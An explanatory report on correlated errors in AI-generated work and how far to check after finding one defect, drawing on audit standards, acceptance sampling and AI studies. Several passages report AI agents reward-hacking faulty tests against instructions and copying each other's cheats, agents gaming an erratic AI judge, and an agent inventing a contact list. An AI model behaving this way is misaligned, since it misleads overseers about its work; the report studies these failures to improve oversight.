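# Correlated errors in AI-generated work: how far to check after one defect is found

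## The problem and a worked example

Correlated errors in AI-generated work are mistakes that recur across many documents, code changes or research results because the same model, instructions or source data produced them. When an organisation finds an error in one of thousands of such pieces, it has to decide whether to repair only that piece, check some of the others, or check them all. The technology news site CNET reviewed all of its several dozen AI-written finance stories in January 2023, after outsiders found errors in one of them. For ten thousand documents, a complete check can cost more than the errors would.

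Manufacturers, accountants and drug makers had to decide how far to check after finding one bad bolt, invoice or tablet long before anyone faced that decision with AI-generated work. Most of the available methods come from them.

### Output and the capacity to check it

AI has made the choice more common because it speeds up production more than it speeds up checking. The clearest measurements come from software, where firms log both. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They estimated the effect of AI coding agents, programs that write and change code with little supervision, using the different dates at which firms adopted them. Lines of code rose by 30%, and pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for a colleague's review, rose by 23%. The estimated gain in finished work was too small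 to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a gain above 12%. The extra work was held up in review, which took longer and more often ended in a request for revisions.

A November revision of the study points the same way with larger numbers. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, it puts the rise in pull requests at 35.7% and the rise in the time from submission to approval at 56.1%. Hiring would not quickly close the gap, since people who already knew the code in question carried out 82.8% of the reviews. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers at these firms seem to have held quality steady and paid for it in delay. (Woodruff adds a fair caution: firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.)

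In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a steeper drop-off among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. With agents that work alongside the programmer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. Demirer et al. attribute this pattern to the steps that people still do, including review.

Software is the favourable case because someone normally reviews a change before it is released. Many organisations have no such review for summaries, research notes or web articles. Unread work then goes straight into use instead of forming a backlog that a manager can see, and the first check happens when a reader notices a mistake.

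Better models won't eliminate the problem if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, gives an example: if AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, 10,000 documents with a 1% error rate contain about 100 bad ones, while 30,000 with a 0.5% error rate contain about 150.

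### Coins and printing plates

An *artifact* is one finished piece of AI-produced work, such as a summary, a code change, a citation or a proof. The *body of work* is all the artifacts that someone has to make a decision about. A *batch* is the part of the body of work that came from one run, with the same model version, prompt (the written instructions to the model) and source data.

A *defect* is a fault that matters for an artifact's use, and a written definition has to settle which faults matter before the checking starts. For example, suppose an auditor is testing the total that customers owe a company and finds a payment booked to the wrong customer. The total is still right, so the error may not count as a misstatement in that test under *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), an audit-sampling standard from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, although it could matter a good deal to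 an auditor looking for fraud.

Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, a proposal for making AI output easier to check, also want auditors to declare their specification in advance. If two auditors then disagree, they can at least see whether they applied different rules of evidence or tolerated different risks. Measuring the *defect rate*, the share of artifacts with at least one defect, also requires a specification set in advance. If reviewers begin by counting wrong dates and later count clumsy phrasing too, the rate rises even though the work hasn't changed.

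If two coins are tossed separately and the first lands heads, the chance of heads on the second is still one half. Errors are *independent* in the same way when learning that one artifact is defective doesn't change the chance of a defect in any other.

*The Admiral Stamps of Canada*, a guide from the Royal Philatelic Society of Canada, separates recurring printing flaws from non-recurring ones. Damage to the printing plate puts a recurring flaw in the same position on every sheet, while a speck of dust spoils a few stamps irregularly. A collector who finds a scratch and suspects the plate has good reason to expect the same scratch on other sheets. Errors are *correlated* when finding one raises the probability of another. The damaged plate is a *shared cause*, a condition that produces the same kind of defect in more than one artifact. In AI work, the shared cause might be a tendency of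 the model, a badly worded prompt or a corrupted file. Researchers have measured shared errors even between models from different companies.

The collectors also can't always tell what caused a flaw from one stamp, because a scratch from the plate and a mark from a stray particle can look alike. An exhibit from BNAPS, a society for collectors of Canadian and other British North American stamps, says that only a second example can prove a flaw constant. Finding one may take enormous luck, because the one-cent green alone has more than 65,000 plate positions.

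A shared cause doesn't have to affect every copy, either. Van Someren notes in *Guide to the Admiral Stamps of Canada* that a scratch may appear partway through a printing or wear off as the plate is used. In AI-generated work, ordinary events can have the same effect, such as a supplier replacing the model halfway through a job or a colleague rewording the prompt and changing it back the next week.

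Unlike a plate, which stamps the same scratch each time, a faulty prompt may cause mistakes only on certain inputs, and the mistakes may be worded differently each time. A shared cause in AI work usually makes defects more likely in the artifacts it affects, but not certain. Some of those artifacts will be fine, so finding a good one does not show that the rest are good.

### Ten thousand contract summaries

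Suppose a company uses an AI model to summarise 10,000 contracts. Its staff wrote five prompt templates, which are standard instructions into which software inserts the text of each contract. They used each template for 2,000 summaries. The work ran in 200 batches of 50, with 40 batches per template. Someone then finds that one summary gives the wrong notice period (the time a party must allow before ending the contract), for example 30 days instead of 90.

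Checking a summary against its contract costs $10. A defect that nobody catches costs $500 on average, through missed deadlines, unwanted renewals and the labour of sorting them out. Before the discovery, the company expected 1% of the summaries to be defective.

On those figures, checking every summary costs $100,000, while leaving in all 100 expected defects would cost $50,000. So before the discovery, the company had no financial reason to read every summary. It would have had one only if it had expected more than 2% of them to be defective. Reading all 2,000 summaries from one template costs $20,000, and reading a whole batch costs $500, the same as one missed defect.

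The 1% average doesn't show how the defects are distributed. Here are three ways exactly 100 defects could be arranged. In the first, they fall at random across all the summaries. In the second, two batches from different templates are entirely wrong, perhaps because the software fed in a damaged file, and all the other summaries are right. In the third, one template mishandles an unusual kind of clause that occurs in 5% of its contracts, so all 100 defects are among that template's 2,000 summaries. The table shows how many more defects the company should expect to find in each place after finding one.

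| Arrangement of the 100 defects | In the other 49 summaries of the same batch | In the other 1,999 summaries of the same template | In the 8,000 summaries from other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | about 0.5 | about 20 | about 79 |
| Two batches entirely wrong | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| One template fails on 5% of its contracts | about 2.4 | 99 | 0 |

The defect rate is 1% in every row. With two ruined batches, spending $490 to check the rest of the batch uncovers 49 defects. With scattered defects, the same spending will more often than not uncover none. Someone who knows only the rate cannot tell which situation the company is in.

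### What should trigger a wider check, and how far it should reach

With an expected error rate of 1%, the company already believed that about 100 of its 10,000 summaries were wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of no defects at all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Finding a defective summary is therefore no surprise, and a company that launched a complete check whenever it found one would in practice always check everything.

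How a defect was found can be evidence about the defect rate. If a reviewer picks one summary at random and it is defective, that had a 1-in-100 chance of happening at the expected rate, which is reason to suspect that the true rate is higher. If the reviewer had already read 99 good summaries, the defect is unsurprising, because at a 1% rate a random sample of 100 contains at least one defect about 63% of the time. A user's complaint is even weaker evidence of a higher rate when the summaries have been in use for months, because users are bound to run into some of the 100 expected defects. The company needs to record how the defect was found while the people involved still remember.

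The kind of defect matters too. A misspelt street name and a wrong notice period may be equally rare, but only the wrong notice period can tie a client to a contract for another year. Some defects also suggest their cause. If a summary changes "three months" to "30 days", the error could be a one-off mistake, or it could come from a template instruction to state every period in days.

The company has to decide whether to check beyond the summary in hand and, if so, which other summaries to open. The *trigger* for a wider check depends on how surprising the discovery was and how much harm the defect can do. The *reach* of that check depends on the cause. A disastrous error that a clerk typed into one summary by hand is a strong trigger, but it has almost no reach once the company has confirmed that the clerk touched nothing else. A mild error from a template may seem too minor to justify a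 wider check, but it can affect 2,000 summaries.

Financial auditors make much the same division. Under the FRC's standard, an auditor who finds an error in a sample must investigate its "nature and cause" and consider what it may mean for other parts of the audit. The Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *ISA 530* (2022), has a heading for this duty. If several errors share a feature, such as a location, product line or period, the auditor may identify every item with that feature and extend the work to those items, which can be far fewer than all the items in the accounts.

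The FRC's standard also lets an auditor treat an error as an anomaly, or one-off, only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after further work has given a high degree of certainty that it does not affect the rest of the population. Presuming that an error is not a one-off seems a sound default for AI output, since many artifacts may share a prompt or a model. But the rule concerns errors in a sample that an auditor selected to be representative, whereas the faulty summary surfaced through a complaint. The company should still look for the cause, but it should not use one complaint to estimate how many other summaries are wrong.

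The possible causes of the notice-period error differ in how many summaries they could affect. If a scanning fault blurred one contract, only that contract's summary is affected. If the fault was in the file used for a batch, 49 other summaries are suspect, and reading them costs $490. If the template's wording caused the error, 1,999 others are suspect, and reading them costs just under $20,000. If the model tends to misread notice clauses whatever the template, every summary in the company's files is open to doubt.

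## How AI errors come to be shared

Suppose the company reruns the faulty contract summary and gets the same wrong notice period. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a chance error may disappear on a new run. An error that recurs over many runs probably comes from the model or its input. Either could have caused errors in other summaries too.

### Errors that one model repeats

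In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if a model gives the same wrong answer every time. To test for this, they take the answer the model rates most probable, then sample 15 more with some randomness. Two answers count as the same if each implies the other. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers match and inconsistent if any differs.

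Tan and colleagues applied this test to trivia and science questions, using nine models from the Qwen and Llama families. The largest had about 70 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. As the models grew, the number of inconsistent errors fell steeply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The bigger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but rerunning the model cannot reveal a larger share of them. These models are small by 2026 standards and the questions had short factual answers, so the exact proportions may not hold for contract summaries.

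Self-consistent errors also escape a popular check, which is to run the model several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Tan and colleagues tested one such detector on a small Llama model's answers to science questions. Given a wrong answer and a right one, the detector rated the wrong one as more suspicious 88% of the time when the errors were inconsistent, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, which is slightly worse than chance.

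Invented software packages are an older example. A coding model sometimes writes a program that loads a package that doesn't exist. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) documented this across many models and found that many of the false names appeared again when they reran the same prompt. An attacker can exploit this by publishing malicious code under a name that a model keeps inventing.

Not all error is of this repeating kind, and the proportion depends on the task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into *bias*, which stays the same from run to run, and *variance*, which changes:

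Error = Bias² + Variance

They then calculate variance as a share of total error, which is 0 if every run goes wrong in the same way and 1 if the errors are purely random. They tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on multiple-choice exams, software repairs and safety tests. On every task, the random share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models' errors were more systematic on easy tasks, but on hard tasks size did not reduce the random share and sometimes increased it.

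This is good evidence against assuming that every AI error is repeated elsewhere. If an agent gets one of 200 steps wrong while reorganising a database, another run may well not repeat the mistake. Summarising a contract is probably closer to the easy tasks, where large models' errors are more systematic. Unfortunately, short routine jobs are also the ones an organisation is likely to run ten thousand times.

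Errors that vary randomly between runs can also be correlated across artifacts. Suppose the company's model misreads an unusual notice clause in 30% of runs, compared with 1% for ordinary clauses. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean squared error for a contract with the unusual clause is 0.30. The squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so 70% of the error counts as random. Rerunning a faulty summary will usually remove the error. But if 100 contracts contain the clause, the company should expect about 30 bad summaries, compared with one if the clause were ordinary, and an employee who dismissed the first error as a fluke because it vanished on a rerun would miss about 29 others.

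### Faults in prompts, documents and tools

A fault outside the model can reach every artifact that passed through the faulty part. A badly worded template can affect only the summaries made with it, but other faults affect a less obvious group. For example, many systems use retrieval, which means they look up relevant documents and add them to the prompt. If the company's glossary of contract terms is out of date, the error reaches only the summaries for which the software retrieved the glossary, and those may come from any batch.

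Tools can produce even stranger patterns of error. Suppose the model calls a small program to convert dates, and the program swaps the day and the month. It turns 3 April into 4 March without reporting an error, leaves 4 April unchanged, and fails visibly on 25 April because there is no 25th month. Over a 365-day year, 132 dates (36%) come out wrong but plausible.

Missing information can do the same damage as wrong information. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent in plain prose. The request doesn't mention a departure airport or cabin class, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. The assumption is usually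 correct, so most bookings look fine, and the errors affect travellers who don't fit it. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with a field for the departure airport, the empty field would stop the booking.

When agents work in a chain, an early fault can pass through all the later steps. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. If a company uses one AI-written plan for a hundred code changes, a flaw in the plan can therefore affect all of them, even if a different agent writes each change.

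Rewording a sound prompt seems to do little about errors that come from the model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether varying the prompt made errors less alike, using twelve models and 224 contest-style programming problems. They used a plain instruction, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Programs written under different prompts failed on the same tests about as often as programs written under the same prompt. If an instruction is false, however, correcting it will remove the errors it caused.

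### Separate authors, same mistake

Software engineers hoped to avoid shared mistakes through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the computer follows the majority of their outputs. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programmers at two universities. Each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran every program on a million random inputs.

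Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, even though each program was very reliable. The programmers had not communicated, but they shared a specification, a similar education and some difficult geometry, which were enough to cause the shared failures. People therefore make shared errors too, but a single AI can produce an unusual amount of work before anyone notices one.

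Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts to implement the original specification. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case entry test. They then ran those 48 on a million random inputs, and 27 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429.

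Many of the failures came from one piece of geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Several of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that covers them, so the program wrongly concludes that they don't fit. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal, and in the work of several companies' agents. (OpenAI's Codex was the only agent product whose admitted programs never failed.)

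The specification also caused some shared failures. It allowed two ways of measuring an angle that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when the program rounds its numbers. This fault in the prompt was subtle, because a careful reader could follow the instructions and still get the "wrong" result.

Ron and colleagues also found that voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs was 131, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. In each of the three languages, 419 is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together, so voting seems to have removed the mistakes peculiar to individual programs but not the shared one.

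Multiple-choice tests let researchers compare far more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

| Set of tests | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
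| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The gap between the last two columns overstates how much the models have in common, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. If three wrong options attracted 60%, 30% and 10% of mistaken answers, two independent test-takers who both answered wrongly would choose the same option 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions. This shouldn't reassure an auditor much, since a contract clause that every reader misreads in the same way also produces shared errors.

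Kim and colleagues also found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement between two models, and a shared base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more often. For two HELM models from different companies, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 60% agreement if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

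Products sold under different brands may use the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A company that bought one to double-check the other would have gained almost nothing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They had to deal with an awkward statistical problem: two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

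CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both will pick the same wrong option on about 0.3% (0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓). Their expected agreement is therefore 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice.

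Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models that had received extra training to follow instructions. The data don't establish what causes the trend. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of it, because when the key is wrong, two good models that agree on the right answer are both marked wrong.

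In programming, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. However, Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while the least similar pair in the programming study combined the strongest model with a middling one. Neither study covers the best models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether their errors are becoming more alike.

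Even in the programming study, the failures were far from independent. Having five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share fell to 24%. No combination did better than the best single model.

A result from Tan and colleagues is more encouraging about using a second model. They took the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors and gave them to a larger Llama model, which consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This is much lower than the 60% from Kim and colleagues, but the two percentages have different denominators. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues included those that Llama got right. The questions Tan and colleagues used were also open-ended, which leaves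 more ways to be wrong.

A company that wants to redo its summaries with another model needs to know what share of the old errors the new model would repeat. If the new model fails on half of the contracts that the old one got wrong, and makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the old errors. Redoing the summaries may still be well worth it, but agreement between the two models doesn't prove that a summary is right. The same overlap makes AI checkers less effective.

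Nogueira and colleagues also found that two defects can look quite different and still have the same cause. They read about 650 faulty programs by hand to find out why each had failed. For one puzzle, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had taken the same shortcut of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on where the values lay.

### Agents that copy one another

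The shared causes described so far exist before the work begins, but a defect can also spread after it appears if agents can read each other's output. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

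Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a file of their teammates' latest code, where an automatic system marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work. Part of the effect came from the acceptance rules alone. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, but showed them no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated.

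Rejecting the bad work did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Deleting the rejected code from the file might work better, but Vaid did not test that. A company that marks a bad code change as rejected but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore get more changes like it.

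The copies can also be hard to recognise. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for identical text would have missed the copies.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels showing which code the system had accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%.

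In the same study, cheating did not always spread. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Within a single conversation, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. This suggests starting a search for related errors with work done while the bad example was in the agent's context.

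Cheating was also the only way to pass Vaid's tasks. An agent gains nothing from a wrong notice period, so that error may spread less easily than cheating, but no rule requires an agent to reject it.

Reid and colleagues describe how an ordinary falsehood spread among AI agents. In mid-2025, agents from several companies shared a chat and a file system in a public experiment called the AI Village. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using different models did not prevent the false belief from spreading through a file that looked like any other.

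That is one anecdote about models that are now old, and experiments with planted cheats can't show how often this happens at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, calls the evidence from deployed multi-agent systems limited. Anthropic, which sells such agents, also acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about how they interact at scale.

### Research results that share a weakness

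Research agents can reach the same result without seeing each other's work. In one automated project, a team of agents had to write an essay defending a set position, and an AI judge scored the drafts. The agents noticed that the scores were erratic and began resubmitting identical drafts in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. When researchers reran the project with a different model, the new team did the same. Both teams also chose the same obscure statistic as their main evidence, although nobody had suggested it.

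Two good researchers should often reach the same answer, so convergence is not always a bad sign. In another project, a rerun arrived at the same sensible approach as the original. But it is a mistake to count a rerun as independent confirmation, because two teams with the same training and instructions may have made the same error.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) how this could mislead a decision about safety. They consider a plan to have AI agents research whether the next AI model is safe to release, and imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the new model is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Each paper could state its own uncertainty correctly, but the ten together could still give false confidence if they all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

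An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the model is safe, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. Ten independent papers would raise the odds to 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if one shared assumption determines all ten results, the other nine papers add no evidence to the first. The odds are then only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the model is unsafe, and the reader could check every paper line by line without finding an error.

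Human research has the same weakness, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They expect it to be worse with AI because the agents share training data and often the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). AI can also produce many more papers to combine. A reader who relies on a few key papers instead has to trust whoever chose them.

Comparing the papers two at a time may also fail to reveal that their errors are linked. Suppose papers A and B are each wrong half the time, independently of each other, and paper C is wrong exactly when only one of them is. Any two of the three look independent, but whether those two are wrong always determines whether the third is. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen but don't measure how often it does. Their argument applies to any report that adds up many AI-generated findings, whether or not it is about safety.

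### What each route puts at risk

The table gives the artifacts that come under suspicion if a defect spread by each route, with the contract company as an example.

| How the error spreads | Artifacts at risk | At the contract company |
|---|---|---|
| One model repeats its mistake | Work by that model on similar inputs, whatever the prompt or batch | Every summary of a contract with the same kind of notice clause |
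| A prompt, document or tool is faulty | Work that used the faulty part while the fault was present | Up to 2,000 summaries for a template, 50 for a batch file, or any summary that drew on the old glossary |
| Different models make the same mistake | Work on the same difficult inputs, including work redone with another model | Replacement summaries of the same contracts from a second supplier |
| Agents copy one another | Work by agents that could read the defective artifact, even after someone rejected it | Summaries by agents that used the faulty one as an example |
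| Research agents share an assumption | All results that rest on the assumption, and any conclusion that combines them | A report on the company's legal risks that treats many summaries as separate evidence |

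## What one error says about the rest

The contract company can repair the one summary it knows to be wrong, but nobody has checked the other 9,999. *How Acceptance Sampling Works* (Wheeler, 2022) calls any judgement about the unchecked items an extrapolation from measured items to unmeasured ones. Extrapolation requires a connection between the two groups, and in 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood showed that in one standard case there is none.

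### When a sample is no guide to the remainder

Suppose an AI system gets each summary wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the company knows p. A checker reads n of the N summaries. The expected number of defects in the rest is (N − n)p, whatever the checker found. If p is 1% and the first 100 of 10,000 summaries happen to contain five defects rather than the expected one, the company should still expect 99 defects in the other 9,900.

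The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* has an example from manufacturing. Items are grouped into lots of 50, and each lot is accepted or rejected as a whole. An inspector checks 5 items from each lot and rejects the lot if any of them is defective. The process makes 4% of its items defective, and these are distributed among the lots at random. The inspector rejects 18.5% of the lots. The table adds the averages that follow from these assumptions.

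| | Accepted lots | Rejected lots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all lots | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Defects among the 5 checked items | 0 | 1.08 |
| Defects among the 45 unchecked items | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Defect rate of the unchecked items | 4% | 4% |
| Defect rate of the whole lot, after removing the defects found | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The accepted lots are below 4% only because each contains five items the inspector knows to be good. The unchecked items have the same defect rate in both columns, so the inspector has rejected almost a fifth of the goods for practically no benefit.

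A sample carries some information about the lot it came from, because the lot includes the sample. *The Validity of Sampling Theory* (Barnett, 1991) replies to two writers who had wrongly concluded from the theorem that a sample carries none. It shows that the correlation between the defects in the sample and the defects in the whole lot is √(n/N), where n is the size of the sample and N the size of the lot. For 100 summaries out of 10,000, that is 0.1, and all of that correlation comes from the 100 that someone has read.

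If a company repairs every defect it finds in a sample, the only defects left are in the part it didn't sample. Ordinary sampling plans don't quite address this case. ISO 2859-2, an international standard for inspecting isolated lots, limits the chance of accepting a bad lot, but it counts the sample as part of the lot. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) shows that a whole lot can meet the standard's quality limit even though the part left after removing an acceptable sample does not. The difference between the two is small when the sample is a small part of the lot.

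Barnett also considers separately the case where someone knows the total number of defects. In that case, the more defects a sample contains, the fewer remain in the rest of the work. An organisation with AI-generated work hardly ever knows the total.

### When the defect rate is uncertain

Mood's result depends on knowing p. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis written for a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, notes that W. Edwards Deming, a critic of mass inspection, used the theorem to argue against sampling plans. Puntel replies that the theorem would be an equally strong argument against control charts, which track a process through regular samples and which most such critics prefer. Deming proposed checking everything or nothing, based on a cost comparison like the one behind the contract company's 2% threshold. Puntel objects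 that this rule needs an accurate value of p, which inspectors seldom have. They would have to check many items to estimate it, and it may change afterwards. The contract company's 1% is also an expectation, and the true rate could be 0.2% or 6%.

When p is uncertain, a defect in the sample is evidence about p, and p also determines how many defects to expect in the remainder. The size of this link takes only a few lines to derive. Let S be the number of defects in the sample and R the number in the remainder. For any particular value of p, the two are independent, with averages np and (N − n)p, so the average of their product is n(N − n)p². Averaging over the possible values of p gives:

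E[SR] = n(N − n)E[p²]

E[S]E[R] = n(N − n)(E[p])²

The covariance of S and R is the difference between these two:

Cov(S, R) = n(N − n)(E[p²] − (E[p])²) = n(N − n)Var(p)

Var(p), the variance of p, measures how unsure the company is about the rate. If it is zero, the covariance is zero and Mood's result holds. If it is positive, more defects in the sample mean more defects in the remainder, on average.

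To get a forecast from this, the company has to describe its uncertainty about p. The usual choice is a *beta distribution*, which has two parameters, a and b. They act like a record of earlier checks that found a defective artifacts and b good ones (neither has to be a whole number). If p follows a beta distribution and the artifacts fail independently once p is fixed, the number of defects in a sample follows a *beta-binomial distribution*. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, use this model to judge manufactured lots. They like it because two parameters can describe many shapes of belief and because updating is easy. The expected rate starts at

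μ = a / (a + b)

and after n random checks that find d defects it becomes

(a + d) / (a + b + n)

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is a number from 0 to 1 that describes how strongly defects in the same group go together. Score each artifact 1 if it is defective and 0 if it is good. The variance of one score is μ(1 − μ), and the covariance between two artifacts' scores is Var(p). For a beta distribution, Var(p) = μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

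ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

A company with strong beliefs about the rate has a large a + b and therefore a small ρ. Now suppose the first artifact it checks is defective. The expected rate for the others becomes

(a + 1) / (a + b + 1) = μ(1 − ρ) + ρ = μ + ρ(1 − μ)

The first defect therefore moves the expected rate a fraction ρ of the way from μ to 100%. (This one formula holds for any distribution of p with the same mean and variance, whereas updating on longer records does depend on the beta shape.)

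If μ is 1% and ρ is 0.091, finding one defect raises the expected rate to 10%, and the company should expect about 1,000 more defects in its 9,999 other summaries. If ρ is 0.001, the expected rate rises to 1.1%, or about 110 more defects. The company's initial estimate carried as much weight as 10 earlier checks in the first case and 999 in the second.

When defects are rare, even a weak correlation between them makes a single defect informative. If one of the five templates fails on 5% of its contracts and the other four never fail, the correlation between two summaries from the same template is only about 0.04. But by the formula, one defect raises the expected rate in its own template from 1% to 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the first defect doubles the expected rate when ρ is about equal to μ.

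In that example, errors are correlated only within a template, so a defect in the bad template is no reason to expect defects in the other four. Each value of ρ applies to one kind of grouping, and the company may need one for templates and another for batches. Food inspectors faced the same difficulty decades ago. *Two-Stage Acceptance Sampling by Attributes* (1952) concerns dried fruit and nuts, which arrive in lots of up to several thousand boxes. It notes that bad items may be unevenly spread between boxes, so counts from randomly chosen boxes don't follow the ordinary binomial distribution. In some cases a negative hypergeometric distribution, another name for the beta-binomial, fits them well enough.

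### Why the clean checks matter

An employee who reports only "I found a bad summary" has left out how many summaries they checked, which is also evidence. The table gives the expected defect rate in the remaining summaries after various random checks, starting from an expected rate of 1% in each case.

| Result of the checks | Expected rate if ρ = 0.091 | Expected rate if ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
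| None yet | 1% | 1% |
| The first summary is defective | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 defect in 10 | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 defect in 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 defect in 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.55% |

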